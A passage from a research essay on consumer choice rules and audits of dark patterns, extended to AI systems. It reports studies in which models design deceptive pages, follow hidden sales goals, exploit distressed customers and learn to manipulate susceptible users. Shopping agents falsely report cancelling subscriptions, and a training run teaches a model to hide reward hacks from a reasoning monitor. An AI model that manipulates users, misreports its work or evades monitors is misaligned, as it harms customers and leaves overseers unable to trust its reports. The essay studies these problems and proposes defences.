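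Willis's own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015), describes how the alternative would work. The firm would pay to test its actual customers in the field instead of volunteers in a laboratory. It would be judged by what those customers understood, not by what a "reasonable consumer" would have understood. If a product's benefits are the confusing part, as with credit repair services, the firm would have to show that customers understand those benefits before they buy.

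A misleading page that complies with a design rule brings in more customers. Under a comprehension rule, that page also lowers the firm's comprehension score, which must reach a required minimum, so designers have a reason to make pages clearer or simplify the product so that it is easier to explain.

The penalties could vary. In his Jotwell review of the proposal, the law professor James Grimmelmann describes a mild version in which regulators use survey results to decide which firms to investigate. A court could also refuse to enforce any term that customers systematically misunderstand, and the harshest version makes failing a benchmark unlawful in itself. In a 2017 article, Willis applied the approach to firms that had already deceived customers. Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud* explains that agencies often dictate the design of such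 a firm's website in great detail, but the firm can follow every instruction and still deceive people. Willis would instead order the firm to reduce customers' confusion to a set level, by whatever means it chooses.

The test has to account for guessing. If 80% of customers answer a yes-or-no question correctly, perhaps only 60% know the answer, because half of the other 40% will guess right. Questions with more options, or ones that customers answer in their own words, reduce this problem. Testing may also cost less than expected, because the sample can be small. If 85% of customers understand a term, a firm needs to question only about 370 customers to have an 80% chance of showing that more than 80% understand it.

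A more serious problem for choice requirements is that a person can understand an offer and still give up on the sixth page of a cancellation process. A comprehension rule would do little about such obstruction, so it has to accompany a limit on steering. Comprehension rules are also largely untried. In 2023, Willis wrote in *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies* that the effectiveness of performance-based remedies in competition law "remains to be seen", though they would be preferable to remedies that had already failed.

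### Reading the firm's own tests

The firm may already have run the experiment the auditor needs. Its records can show every version it tried, who saw each one, and how many people accepted, complained or later cancelled. Strahilevitz told California's privacy agency that outsiders are "playing catch up with in-house social scientists". The records also show what the firm knew, which matters under the state's rules on dark patterns.

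Even if the firm never tested its current design against a neutral one, an auditor can sometimes estimate the difference from earlier tests. If the site began with two equal buttons and three later changes raised acceptance by 3, 4 and 5 points, the current design raises acceptance by roughly 12 points. This estimate will be somewhat too high, because firms keep the versions that did well in tests and some of those did well by chance. It is still a good reason to order a direct comparison.

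In Europe, the Digital Services Act already lets regulators ask the largest platforms to explain how they design and test their algorithms. For other firms, investigators often see records of design and testing only after they open a case, as the FTC did with Amazon. A law could require firms to log every version of a consent request, with its dates, audience and results. Some consent management platforms offer A/B testing to their customers, so a regulator could get the records for many websites by asking one platform.

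If test results can become evidence, some firms will stop testing or stop recording the results. Requiring firms to keep records solves part of this problem, especially if the regulator may presume that missing records were unfavorable to the firm. Firms could also report selectively, so an auditor should check a few of the logged results against live traffic.

### How firms can defeat an audit

A firm that optimizes its design to get around a rule can also optimize it to get past an audit, for example by showing the worst design only to people who are unlikely to be auditors. Some websites already vary their banners by location. Of 1,003 EU websites that Grossman and colleagues reached from both Paris and New York, 139 showed the American visitor a different banner or none, although the GDPR protected that visitor too. The researchers had no reason to think that these differences were meant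 to evade inspectors, but a firm could use the same technique for that purpose.

Repeated visits help an auditor find an aggressive design if the site picks its targets at random. If 5% of visitors get the design, an auditor who makes 20 separate visits has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and 60 visits raise the chance to 95%. But if the site shows the design only to phone users in one region, an auditor at an office computer will never see it. The auditor then needs the firm's log of which visitors saw which version, or recordings from a varied panel of ordinary people.

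Sites can also recognise the auditor's software. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browser set-ups. Sites blocked about 7% of visits from three of them and 15% from the fourth, which ran Chromium without a visible window. 46% of sites checked for properties that exist only in automated browsers. Most detection software has legitimate purposes, such as stopping people who try stolen passwords, and the study doesn't show that any site gives auditors a cleaner banner. But blocking alone can distort results, because it was most common on sites served by the network companies Cloudflare (37%) and Akamai (26%), and a crawl therefore loses those sites disproportionately. Of 81 crawling studies that Gundelach and colleagues reviewed, 83% didn't mention blocking.

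Auditors can disguise their crawlers. Sakib and colleagues found that software built to avoid detection largely removed the extra blocking that ordinary crawlers met beyond a site's front page, but it didn't record any more tracking. Sun and colleagues did not disguise their agent because doing so might undermine the sites' safeguards. A regulator with a legal right to inspect has less reason to avoid using a disguised crawler.

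Willis's comparison with emissions standards is a warning, because a company can design its product to behave well only when tested. In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect a laboratory test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had first noticed the discrepancy by measuring cars in ordinary driving. The equivalent for a website is to measure real visitors' choices, since a firm that behaves well towards those visitors during the audit gives up the acceptances it wanted from them.

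A firm can also start optimizing for any published measure. If the comprehension test always covers automatic renewal, the firm will put that fact in bold and leave the price in grey text. If the auditor compares only two versions of a banner, the firm can move the pressure to an earlier page that both groups see. Acceptance rates then rise in both groups, and the measured steering effect may even fall.

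Regulators can respond by publishing what they measure while keeping the details secret and changing them, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. Suppose the regulator has 20 questions about a subscription, each on a different fact, and draws five at random for each audit. If a firm has made only five of those facts clear, the chance that the audit covers exactly those five is one in 15,504. The auditor can also vary the dates, the point at which the measurement starts and the delay before people can reverse their choice. This is fair to firms as long as the duty is public, because a firm that has informed its customers doesn't need to know the questions.

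A firm that expects to lose may dispute the neutral design instead, so the regulator should publish that design before the test begins.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 17.8% to 22% (4.2 points) among people with a university degree, and from 7.2% to 17.8% (10.6 points) among people with no more than a high school education. Under a five-point limit, these designs would pass an audit that tested only graduates, even though their effect on the least educated group was more than twice the limit.

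To check a group separately, the auditor needs a full sample from that group. If the group makes up 5% of visitors, finding 1,040 members for each version means testing about 20,800 visitors per version. Checking more groups also makes a firm that steers no one more likely to fail at least one check. With an 80% chance of passing in each of ten separate groups, it would pass in all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% takes roughly 2,250 people per version in each group. The auditor should therefore choose a few groups in advance, based on who the rule is meant to protect.

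Firms often don't know their visitors' education or health, and an audit shouldn't give them a reason to collect such information. An auditor can avoid this by using a panel of volunteers who give those details only to the auditor. For other groups, the firm already has the data. Banks knew which customers overdrew most often, since they aimed their marketing at those customers, so a regulator could have required separate results for that group from the start.

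## What AI systems do when they design, present or make choices for people

AI models now write the web pages on which people make choices, advise customers in chat windows, and shop as agents, which are programs that operate websites on a user's behalf. Researchers have found steering in all three roles, but its causes differ, and the cause affects how people can stop it.

Steering is instructed when someone orders it, usually in the system prompt. The company deploying a model uses this text, which customers don't see, to set the model's task. Steering is copied when a model reproduces sales tricks that are common in its training data. It is learned when developers train a model to raise a score, such as users' approval, and steering raises that score.

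A company can stop instructed steering by deleting the instruction. Correcting copied steering takes better data or later training, but it has no built-in reason to become worse than its source material. Learned steering does have such a reason, because training keeps strengthening whatever works, including tactics that no human designer has tried. Researchers measure the effect of an instruction by running the same model with and without it. To show that a model learned to steer, they have to compare it before and after training. Outsiders can rarely do that, so most published experiments test instructions.

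### Writing the page

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models write parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a banner with current deals and a form for cancelling a membership. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. Each model wrote 15 kinds of component, six times each under each of three prompts, and explained its design choices. Interaction designers then checked all 1,080 components by hand.

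When the prompt didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of the components contained at least one deceptive design. A prompt with nine business goals, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned baskets, raised the share to 68.3%, although none of the goals called for deception. A prompt with seven usability principles lowered it from 52.5% to 46.7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

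The type of component mattered even more than the prompt. All 72 deal banners had a deceptive design, as did 82% of the cancellation forms, but only 6% of the search panels did. The most extreme cancellation forms had a "Pause Membership" button and no button for cancelling.

These percentages probably overstate the effect on customers. Of the 1,061 deceptive elements the designers counted, 226 were colours meant to encourage an action. The designers often relied on the model's own explanation of these, for example that red would create urgency, but button colour had little effect in the consent banner experiments. Another 114 were cases of missing information, often a privacy notice that a developer might have put elsewhere on the site. The 31 pop-ups that offered no way back are more worrying, because customers can't easily leave.

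Chen and colleagues compared their results with the 2019 crawl of shopping websites by Mathur and colleagues. On those websites, 91% of the dark patterns relied on social pressure or urgency, such as low-stock messages, and 5.6% on visual tricks and hidden information. In the models' components, the shares were 14% and 63%. This difference is weak evidence against simple copying, because the crawl largely missed visual tricks and a shopping basket on its own has little room for messages about other customers. The people whose ratings helped to train the models may also have liked bright, busy pages, and the audit can't show whether the models copied dark patterns from existing websites or learned them from those ratings.

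In a second study, with two of the models and six kinds of component, Chen and colleagues tried three more prompts. Deceptive designs appeared in 54.2% of components by default, 48.6% when the models were told to avoid them, 45.8% when they were given a definition of deception, and 38.9% when they were given a list of human values such as privacy and informed consent. The differences were not statistically significant overall, and nearly all the improvement came from one model. With the list of values, Gemini's deceptive components fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

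In an earlier experiment by Krauß and colleagues, 20 people used ChatGPT to make product or checkout pages that would increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT gave no warning. A shop owner can therefore publish a dark pattern without having heard the term. A small firm with enough visitors can also use a model to produce fifty versions of a page in an afternoon and then test them, which used to require a design department.

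### Advising customers with a hidden goal

DarkBench, a 2025 test by Kran and colleagues, put 660 prompts to 14 language models. According to *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, 48% of the responses contained at least one dark pattern. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to draw out dark patterns, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in ordinary conversations. They also counted flattery and attempts to keep the user chatting, which don't necessarily affect any decision.

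DarkBench gave the models nothing to sell, but a company that puts an assistant on its website often wants it to sell something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with a sales goal in the system prompt. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each. First they asked each model 20 times, with no goal, which option it would choose, and kept the decisions on which it had a clear preference. Then they told the model to get the customer to take the other option.

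In one case, a customer who is very short of money asks whether to take an airline's offer of a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal, but with the goal, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

The baseline is each model's advice without a company goal, so any increase comes from the instruction to steer. Nine open-source models pushed the company's option in 13.9% of replies when given no goal and in 54.1% when given one. The figure rose to 62.5% when the prompt added that management and the legal team had approved the goal, and to 69.3% when it offered the model 100 points for success and asked it to consider the customer's fears. When the prompt only stated the goal, three Gemini models pushed the option in 87% to 91% of replies, GPT-4.1-mini in 67%, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 31%. GPT-6.1-sol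 did so in 2% or less, however the researchers worded the instruction. A model can evidently decline to steer customers, but not all newer models do. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Gemini model tested, was among the most compliant.

The simplest instruction named a goal and no method. Twelve of the 15 models used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. To tell this apart from ordinary selling, Jiang and colleagues paired each message from a vulnerable customer with one from a customer who was calm or had plenty of money, and calculated:

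targeting effect = (increase caused by the goal among vulnerable customers) − (increase caused by the goal among the others)

For the open-source models, the targeting effect, meaning the increase in the share of replies that use the customer's situation as pressure, was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. The models mostly told people short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment. The instruction explains why the models pressured customers, but the experiment can't show whether they copied these arguments from human salespeople or learned them in training.

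An outsider may not be able to tell that an assistant was instructed to pursue a sales goal. When assistants were instructed to hide the goal and sound neutral, software trained to recognise replies written with a sales goal did little better than chance on the closed models. Two people who judged 50 such replies got 56% and 66% of them right. A regulator who wants to hold the company responsible would therefore need to see the system prompt.

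The study used invented scenarios with a single reply per conversation. Two other language models did most of the labelling, though human checkers largely agreed with them. The study measured only what the assistants wrote and did not test whether customers would have followed the advice.

### Companion apps

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, can interfere with a user's choice to stop talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In roughly two out of five, the app replied with a tactic such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

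One of the six apps never used these tactics, so a companion app can work without them. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they couldn't tell where the tactics came from. The companies may have written clinginess into the characters' instructions, trained the models to prolong conversations, or started from models whose training data contains a lot of melodramatic fiction. A company that measures success by time spent in the app has little reason to find out the cause.

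### Training on users' approval

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of learned steering in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to get good ratings from users, played by another language model, in conversations such as asking for advice or booking help. After training, the models reliably manipulated users, although nobody had told them to. In the booking conversations, for example, a model learned to report success after the booking system had returned an error, because users gave their rating before they could find out.

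Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training would produce this. Suppose honest advice gets an average rating of 7 out of 10 from everyone, and telling people what they want to hear gets 9 from the susceptible 2% and 2 from the rest.

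| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 7.00 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04 |

Training favours the last row even though the gain is tiny. A developer who watches the average rating would hardly see it change, and a tester who tries the model with 20 randomly chosen users has a 67% chance of including no susceptible users (0.98²⁰). The result was similar when American banks aimed their overdraft marketing at the heaviest overdrafters, although the banks needed staff and consultants to identify those customers.

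The experiment used simulated users and small models, so it shows what training on approval can produce, not how often this happens in products. In a milder case that did reach the public, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened the part of the signal that kept flattery in check. Its A/B tests had not revealed the problem, because the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

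### How far people follow

A manipulative reply doesn't always change anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the tactics and their effects, using Gemini 3 Pro. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with the model, and others read one-sided cards about it. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but no list of tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

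In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the prompt asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when it did not. The instruction therefore accounted for most, but not all, of the manipulation in the replies where it was given.

The additional manipulation had no consistent effect. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the supplement task, more people reversed their preference when the prompt asked for manipulative tactics. But the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results from India differed from the British and American ones on most measures. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well it succeeds.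 This is a good reason not to judge an assistant by counting suspicious phrases.

Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective and found that it could greatly affect what people chose. According to Jiang and colleagues, participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

### Agents that meet dark patterns

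When an agent shops or fills in a form, the page steers the agent, and the user may never see the choice. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested this with 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task contained a dark pattern that the agent could avoid, such as preselected premium shipping. On the generated sites, dark patterns succeeded against agents in 60% to 79% of attempts and against people in 31%. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result.

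Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, found no such gap between agents and people. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live shopping, travel and media websites and wrote 313 tasks around them. Most of the 29 human participants thought the dark patterns were part of the original websites. The two studies tested several of the same models, so their results can be compared.

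| Who was choosing | Dark pattern succeeded in DECEPTICON (generated sites) | Dark pattern succeeded in SusBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% and 37.6% (two agents) |
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |

People did about equally well in both studies, while the same models did twice as badly in DECEPTICON. The agents did nearly as badly on DECEPTICON's copies of real websites as on its artificial ones, so artificial websites can't be the whole reason. Differences in the software connecting the models to the browser may explain some of the gap, but differences in the tasks probably explain more. In SusBench, false claims about popularity accompanied offers that the user hadn't asked for, and agents turned down more than nine in ten. DECEPTICON included vague requests, such as buying the "best"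 air fryer, where an agent could mistake a promotion for information about quality. Claims about popularity succeeded in 60% to 94% of attempts in DECEPTICON, depending on the agent.

In SusBench, agents and people failed on the same designs. Agents were almost never misled by a faint "No thanks" button, but they left unwanted preselected options in place 63% to 87% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Agents may have copied human browsing habits, or preselected options may be easy for anyone to miss. In either case, companies would still gain from preselecting options if agents made the choices instead of customers.

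### Whether stronger models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns worked more often on more capable models. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% with the smallest model to 73.7% with the largest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could use 16,384 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning instead of 256, the rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. More reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

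Some of this increase may come from weak models failing before they reach the dark pattern. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest. But longer reasoning also did harm. In the air fryer task, a pop-up urged shoppers to secure one air fryer before it disappeared. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed this as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up, later reconsidered it as a possible sign of a good product, and bought the advertised air fryer.

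Tests on newer models suggest the opposite. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents shopping tasks in which exactly one product best met the user's request. When the products were presented plainly, agents from five model families bought the best one 78.6% of the time. Adding sponsored listings, charges that appeared late, preselected extras and other common sales techniques cut this to 17.3%, although every fact on the page stayed true.

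Stronger models did better. On the general shopping site, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% of the time with a lot. The smaller models in its family, Terra and Luna, bought it 11.7% and 0% of the time with little reasoning, and GPT-5 also scored 0%.

The wording of the request may explain part of the reversal. Li and colleagues gave the agents specific criteria, such as the lightest laptop under a certain price, so an agent that reasoned for longer could check the page against them. An agent told to buy the "best" air fryer had to decide what "best" meant, and the website could influence that decision. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the newer models may also just be better.

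Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6-Sol, failed when a large search was combined with sales techniques. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, it found the best one in 90% of attempts under plain presentation, but in none of 50 with the sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. The study had no human comparison. A person would probably have stopped early too, but reading 88 pages is the kind of work people give to an agent.

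Prominence also changed how agents judged products they had already seen. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

Asking GPT-5.6-Sol to be careful helped only a little. A prompt to search widely and check its choice raised its success on the large catalogue from 0% to 13.3%. Success reached 80% when the software made the model write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking its evidence before buying. The checks more than doubled the running time in a related test.

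### Answers the user never gave

An agent can also break a choice requirement without any pressure from the website, by making a decision that the user had asked to make. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 open-weight models, released between August 2025 and August 2026, on simulated bookings. The user instructed the agent to ask before sharing either of two named personal details. On pages without added pressure, agents shared such a detail without asking in 22% of runs. The service nearly always needed the detail, so a reviewer who checked only whether the data went to the right place would have found nothing wrong, even though the user had lost the chance to refuse.

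Agents also skipped other questions. When the user's notes said a preference was undecided and told the agent to ask before booking, it asked in only 46% of runs. The models that followed the user's wishes best also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, though part of this correlation comes from the smallest models, which repeated the same question until they ran out of steps.

Adding two "recommended" fields to a form raised the share of runs in which agents sent unneeded personal information from 2.4% to 58%. Sponsored labels had little effect, in contrast to Li and colleagues' results. Liu suggests this may be because the user had asked for the cheapest suitable option and all six prices were visible on one page.

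The test also included cancelling a subscription on a site that offered discounts and a pause. When the user's instructions included a sentence ruling out such offers in advance, agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. When the same request to cancel came without that sentence, they accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts. Four of the models accounted for all 168, and one of them, the small model Gemma-4-E2B, accepted every time.

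The agent failed to cancel in 440 attempts on these obstructive pages, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had succeeded. The user would keep paying for a subscription they believed was cancelled, much like the Amazon customers who left the cancellation process before finishing it. The agent's report would list the request as completed, and only the company's subscription records would show the error.

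The designs in all of these tests stayed the same from one attempt to the next. A real shop could keep improving its design, because an agent is much easier to experiment on than a customer. The shop could run the same model thousands of times on a private copy of its website, without losing a sale or annoying anyone, and keep the layout that sells most. Cuvin and colleagues used one round of such improvement when they generated their websites, and nobody has published how a hundred rounds would affect the strongest current agents.

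## Writing and testing a choice requirement for an AI system

Most of the evidence on how choice requirements fail comes from firms' websites. The central finding is that a rule about the form of a choice doesn't stop a search for more acceptances. This should apply to AI models too, because the finding depends only on the search keeping whatever scores best, whether or not anyone intended it, and training a model is also a search of this kind.

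A developer writes the reward used in training and can stop rewarding agreement, whereas a regulator has to take a firm's interest in acceptances as given. Steering is therefore easier to avoid in a model than on a website that earns money from tracking. But the developer's own revenue may depend on how many decisions the assistant handles, and the company that deploys the model can add a sales goal in the system prompt.

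A model can also adapt its wording to each person, which a single web page can't do. Suppose one phrasing persuades 70% of busy people and 30% of cautious ones, while another does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, a website that must pick one phrasing gets 50% agreement, and a model that can tell the groups apart gets 70%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such a system could also gradually change what its users want, which it calls "preference laundering". Akbulut and colleagues cite one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive than generic ones and another that found only small effects. The website figures may therefore understate what a model can do, by an unknown amount.

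Conversations also have no fixed layout, so the measured effects of hidden buttons and pre-ticked boxes can't simply be applied to them. The effects of wording are more relevant. Inspection is harder because every user reads different text. Jiang and colleagues trained software to spot replies that use a customer's circumstances to pressure them, and it was right 79% of the time on test sets in which half of the replies did so. Such replies may be rarer in practice. If 5% of replies were exploitative and the software were equally accurate on both kinds, about five in six of the replies it flagged would not be exploitative. However, an auditor with access to the model has one advantage over a website inspector, because the auditor can send the model the same message a thousand times and study the range of replies.

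### A rule that only requires confirmation

Suppose an assistant orders a household's groceries. The user chooses the items each week, but the assistant could take over choosing them. The developer first writes this rule: "The user must confirm before the assistant takes over the weekly order."

Suppose training gives the model one point when a user lets it choose the weekly order and none otherwise. The model sometimes writes, "I'll handle the weekly order from now on so you never run out. OK?", and 65% of users agree. At other times it writes, "Would you like me to choose the weekly order, or would you rather keep choosing it yourself?", and 40% let the model choose. The first phrasing earns 0.65 points on average and the second 0.40.

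In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each phrasing by a factor proportional to its average reward. The odds of the first phrasing against the second then grow by a factor of 0.65 ÷ 0.40 = 1.625 per round. If the model starts by using both equally often, it uses the first 92% of the time after five rounds and 99% after ten. Even if it starts by using the first in only 1% of conversations, it reaches 99% within 20 rounds.

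All of these conversations comply with the rule, because the assistant never takes over without a confirmation. But if the second phrasing is neutral, the steering effect is 25 percentage points, and at least 38% of the agreements (25 of 65) come from people who would otherwise have kept the decision.

### Strengthening the rule

The developer can start by changing the training reward to score how well the assistant explained the choice and how well the user understood it, instead of giving a point for agreement. The scale can be the same whether the user agrees or declines.

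This can still favour agreement by accident, because people who refuse may leave sooner and answer fewer of the questions that test their understanding. If those who agree score 0.8 on average and those who refuse score 0.7, the pushy phrasing averages 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.765, and the neutral one averages 0.740. Training would still settle on the pushy phrasing, but in about 140 rounds instead of ten. The developer can remove most of this advantage by comparing each user's score only with the scores of people who gave the same answer.

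The developer can next add a comparison with a neutral phrasing. A person writes a fixed question, the software shows it in a random share of conversations with the two options in random order, and the developer penalises any large difference between how often users agree to that question and how often they agree to the assistant's own wording. The penalty should apply whether the assistant's wording raises or lowers agreement, because an assistant that talks people out of handing over a tedious job is also steering them.

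A model that learned to steer users during training may also steer them when its prompt contains no sales goal, so the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used, a model's advice without a sales goal, isn't enough here. A developer needs to compare the trained assistant with the fixed question or with a copy of the model saved before this training. The comparison should cover the whole conversation, since the assistant could mention last week's forgotten milk two messages before asking a neutral question. Some users should talk to the trained assistant throughout and others to the saved copy. Williams and colleagues found that training can teach a model to manipulate only a few susceptible users, so the developer should also compare results within the groups most likely to be susceptible.

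A limit on repeated requests must be defined more broadly for an assistant than for a website, where each banner is plainly a request. An assistant that offers to "just do this week's order" four weeks in a row has taken over the ordering without ever asking to. The limit should cover any suggestion that the assistant make a choice the user has reserved for themselves. Software outside the model should count these suggestions, so that the model can't reinterpret the limit to allow another one.

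The assistant should not penalize users for refusing. If users who keep the decision have to answer nine questions about brands every week, while everyone else gets their groceries without being asked, the assistant is obstructing refusal. The developer can check this by measuring how long an order takes for users who refused, before and after the request. Reversing an agreement should take one message, and the agreement should expire on the same schedule as a refusal.

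Finally, the developer should keep some measures out of training. A separate system could ask users a month later, in neutral words, whether they want the decision back. A model rewarded for low reversal rates might learn to discourage users from taking decisions back. Even without that reward, a developer who compares 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the best audit score is still optimizing for that score. At least one measure should therefore play no part in choosing between versions.

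### When training removes only the visible sign

A case Google reported in October 2026 shows why this separation matters. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run that accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for "reward hacks", which are solutions that score well without doing the task properly.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

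If the solution features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run where Google had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

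A developer who penalised the grocery assistant for phrases such as "you'll regret it" would risk the same result, because the model could drop the phrases and find another way to get 65% agreement. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative phrases don't reliably predict whether people change their minds, so the developer should count them only as a supplementary audit measure.

### When agreement pays off later

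Training can still reward the grocery assistant for pressing users to agree, even if it scores the request itself fairly. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each week it chooses the order and 0.9 for each week the user does, because users who choose sometimes abandon the order halfway. Over a year, an agreement is worth 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 extra points. The pushy phrasing raises agreement by 25 percentage points, so it earns an average of 0.25 × 5.2 = 1.3 more points per user. If training credits the request with the points earned in later weeks, any penalty for steering has to outweigh that gain.

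In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive instead of outweighing it. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify what a good state for it would be and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs, and a user's willingness to hand over a decision also fits. An agent has an incentive to control something when a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Here the path runs from the phrasing, through the user's answer, to the following year's points.

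A path-specific objective leaves that path out of the calculation. It scores each action as if the delicate part of the environment had developed as it would under a default action, such as asking the neutral question.

| Phrasing | Points per year under ordinary training | Points per year under a path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 0.65 × 52 + 0.35 × 46.8 = 50.2 | 0.40 × 52 + 0.60 × 46.8 = 48.9 |
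| Neutral | 0.40 × 52 + 0.60 × 46.8 = 48.9 | 48.9 |

With this objective, the model gains nothing by moving users from "no" to "yes". It can still act on a "yes" when it gets one, as a toy example in the paper shows. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

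The method has two main weaknesses. It requires knowing what would have happened under the default action, and experiments can't establish this without further assumptions when effects unfold over several steps. Asking a randomly chosen group of users the neutral question would show that 40% agree, which is enough for the table, but not how each user's taste in food would have developed over the year.

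The other weakness is that an agent can cause harm without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever a recommender system showed them. The method slowed this change in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even with random recommendations. The method protects people only where accidental influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

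*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in the paper's technical sense, only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Cutting the path therefore removes the intention. But a choice requirement also protects users from unintended pressure, so the developer still has to measure the steering effect.

### Penalising changes in what people want

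Another approach is to measure the recommender's influence on users' preferences and subtract it from the reward, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first trained a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then defined two reference points that they considered fairly safe: the preferences users started with, and those users would have developed under random recommendations. The penalised recommender had to choose items that users would value under both sets of preferences, as well as under their current ones.

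| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-term training produced the most engaged users, but it did so by changing them so that they made choices their earlier selves would not have valued. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, and left the system less engaging than the one trained only for immediate results. A company that earns money from engagement would have little reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily.

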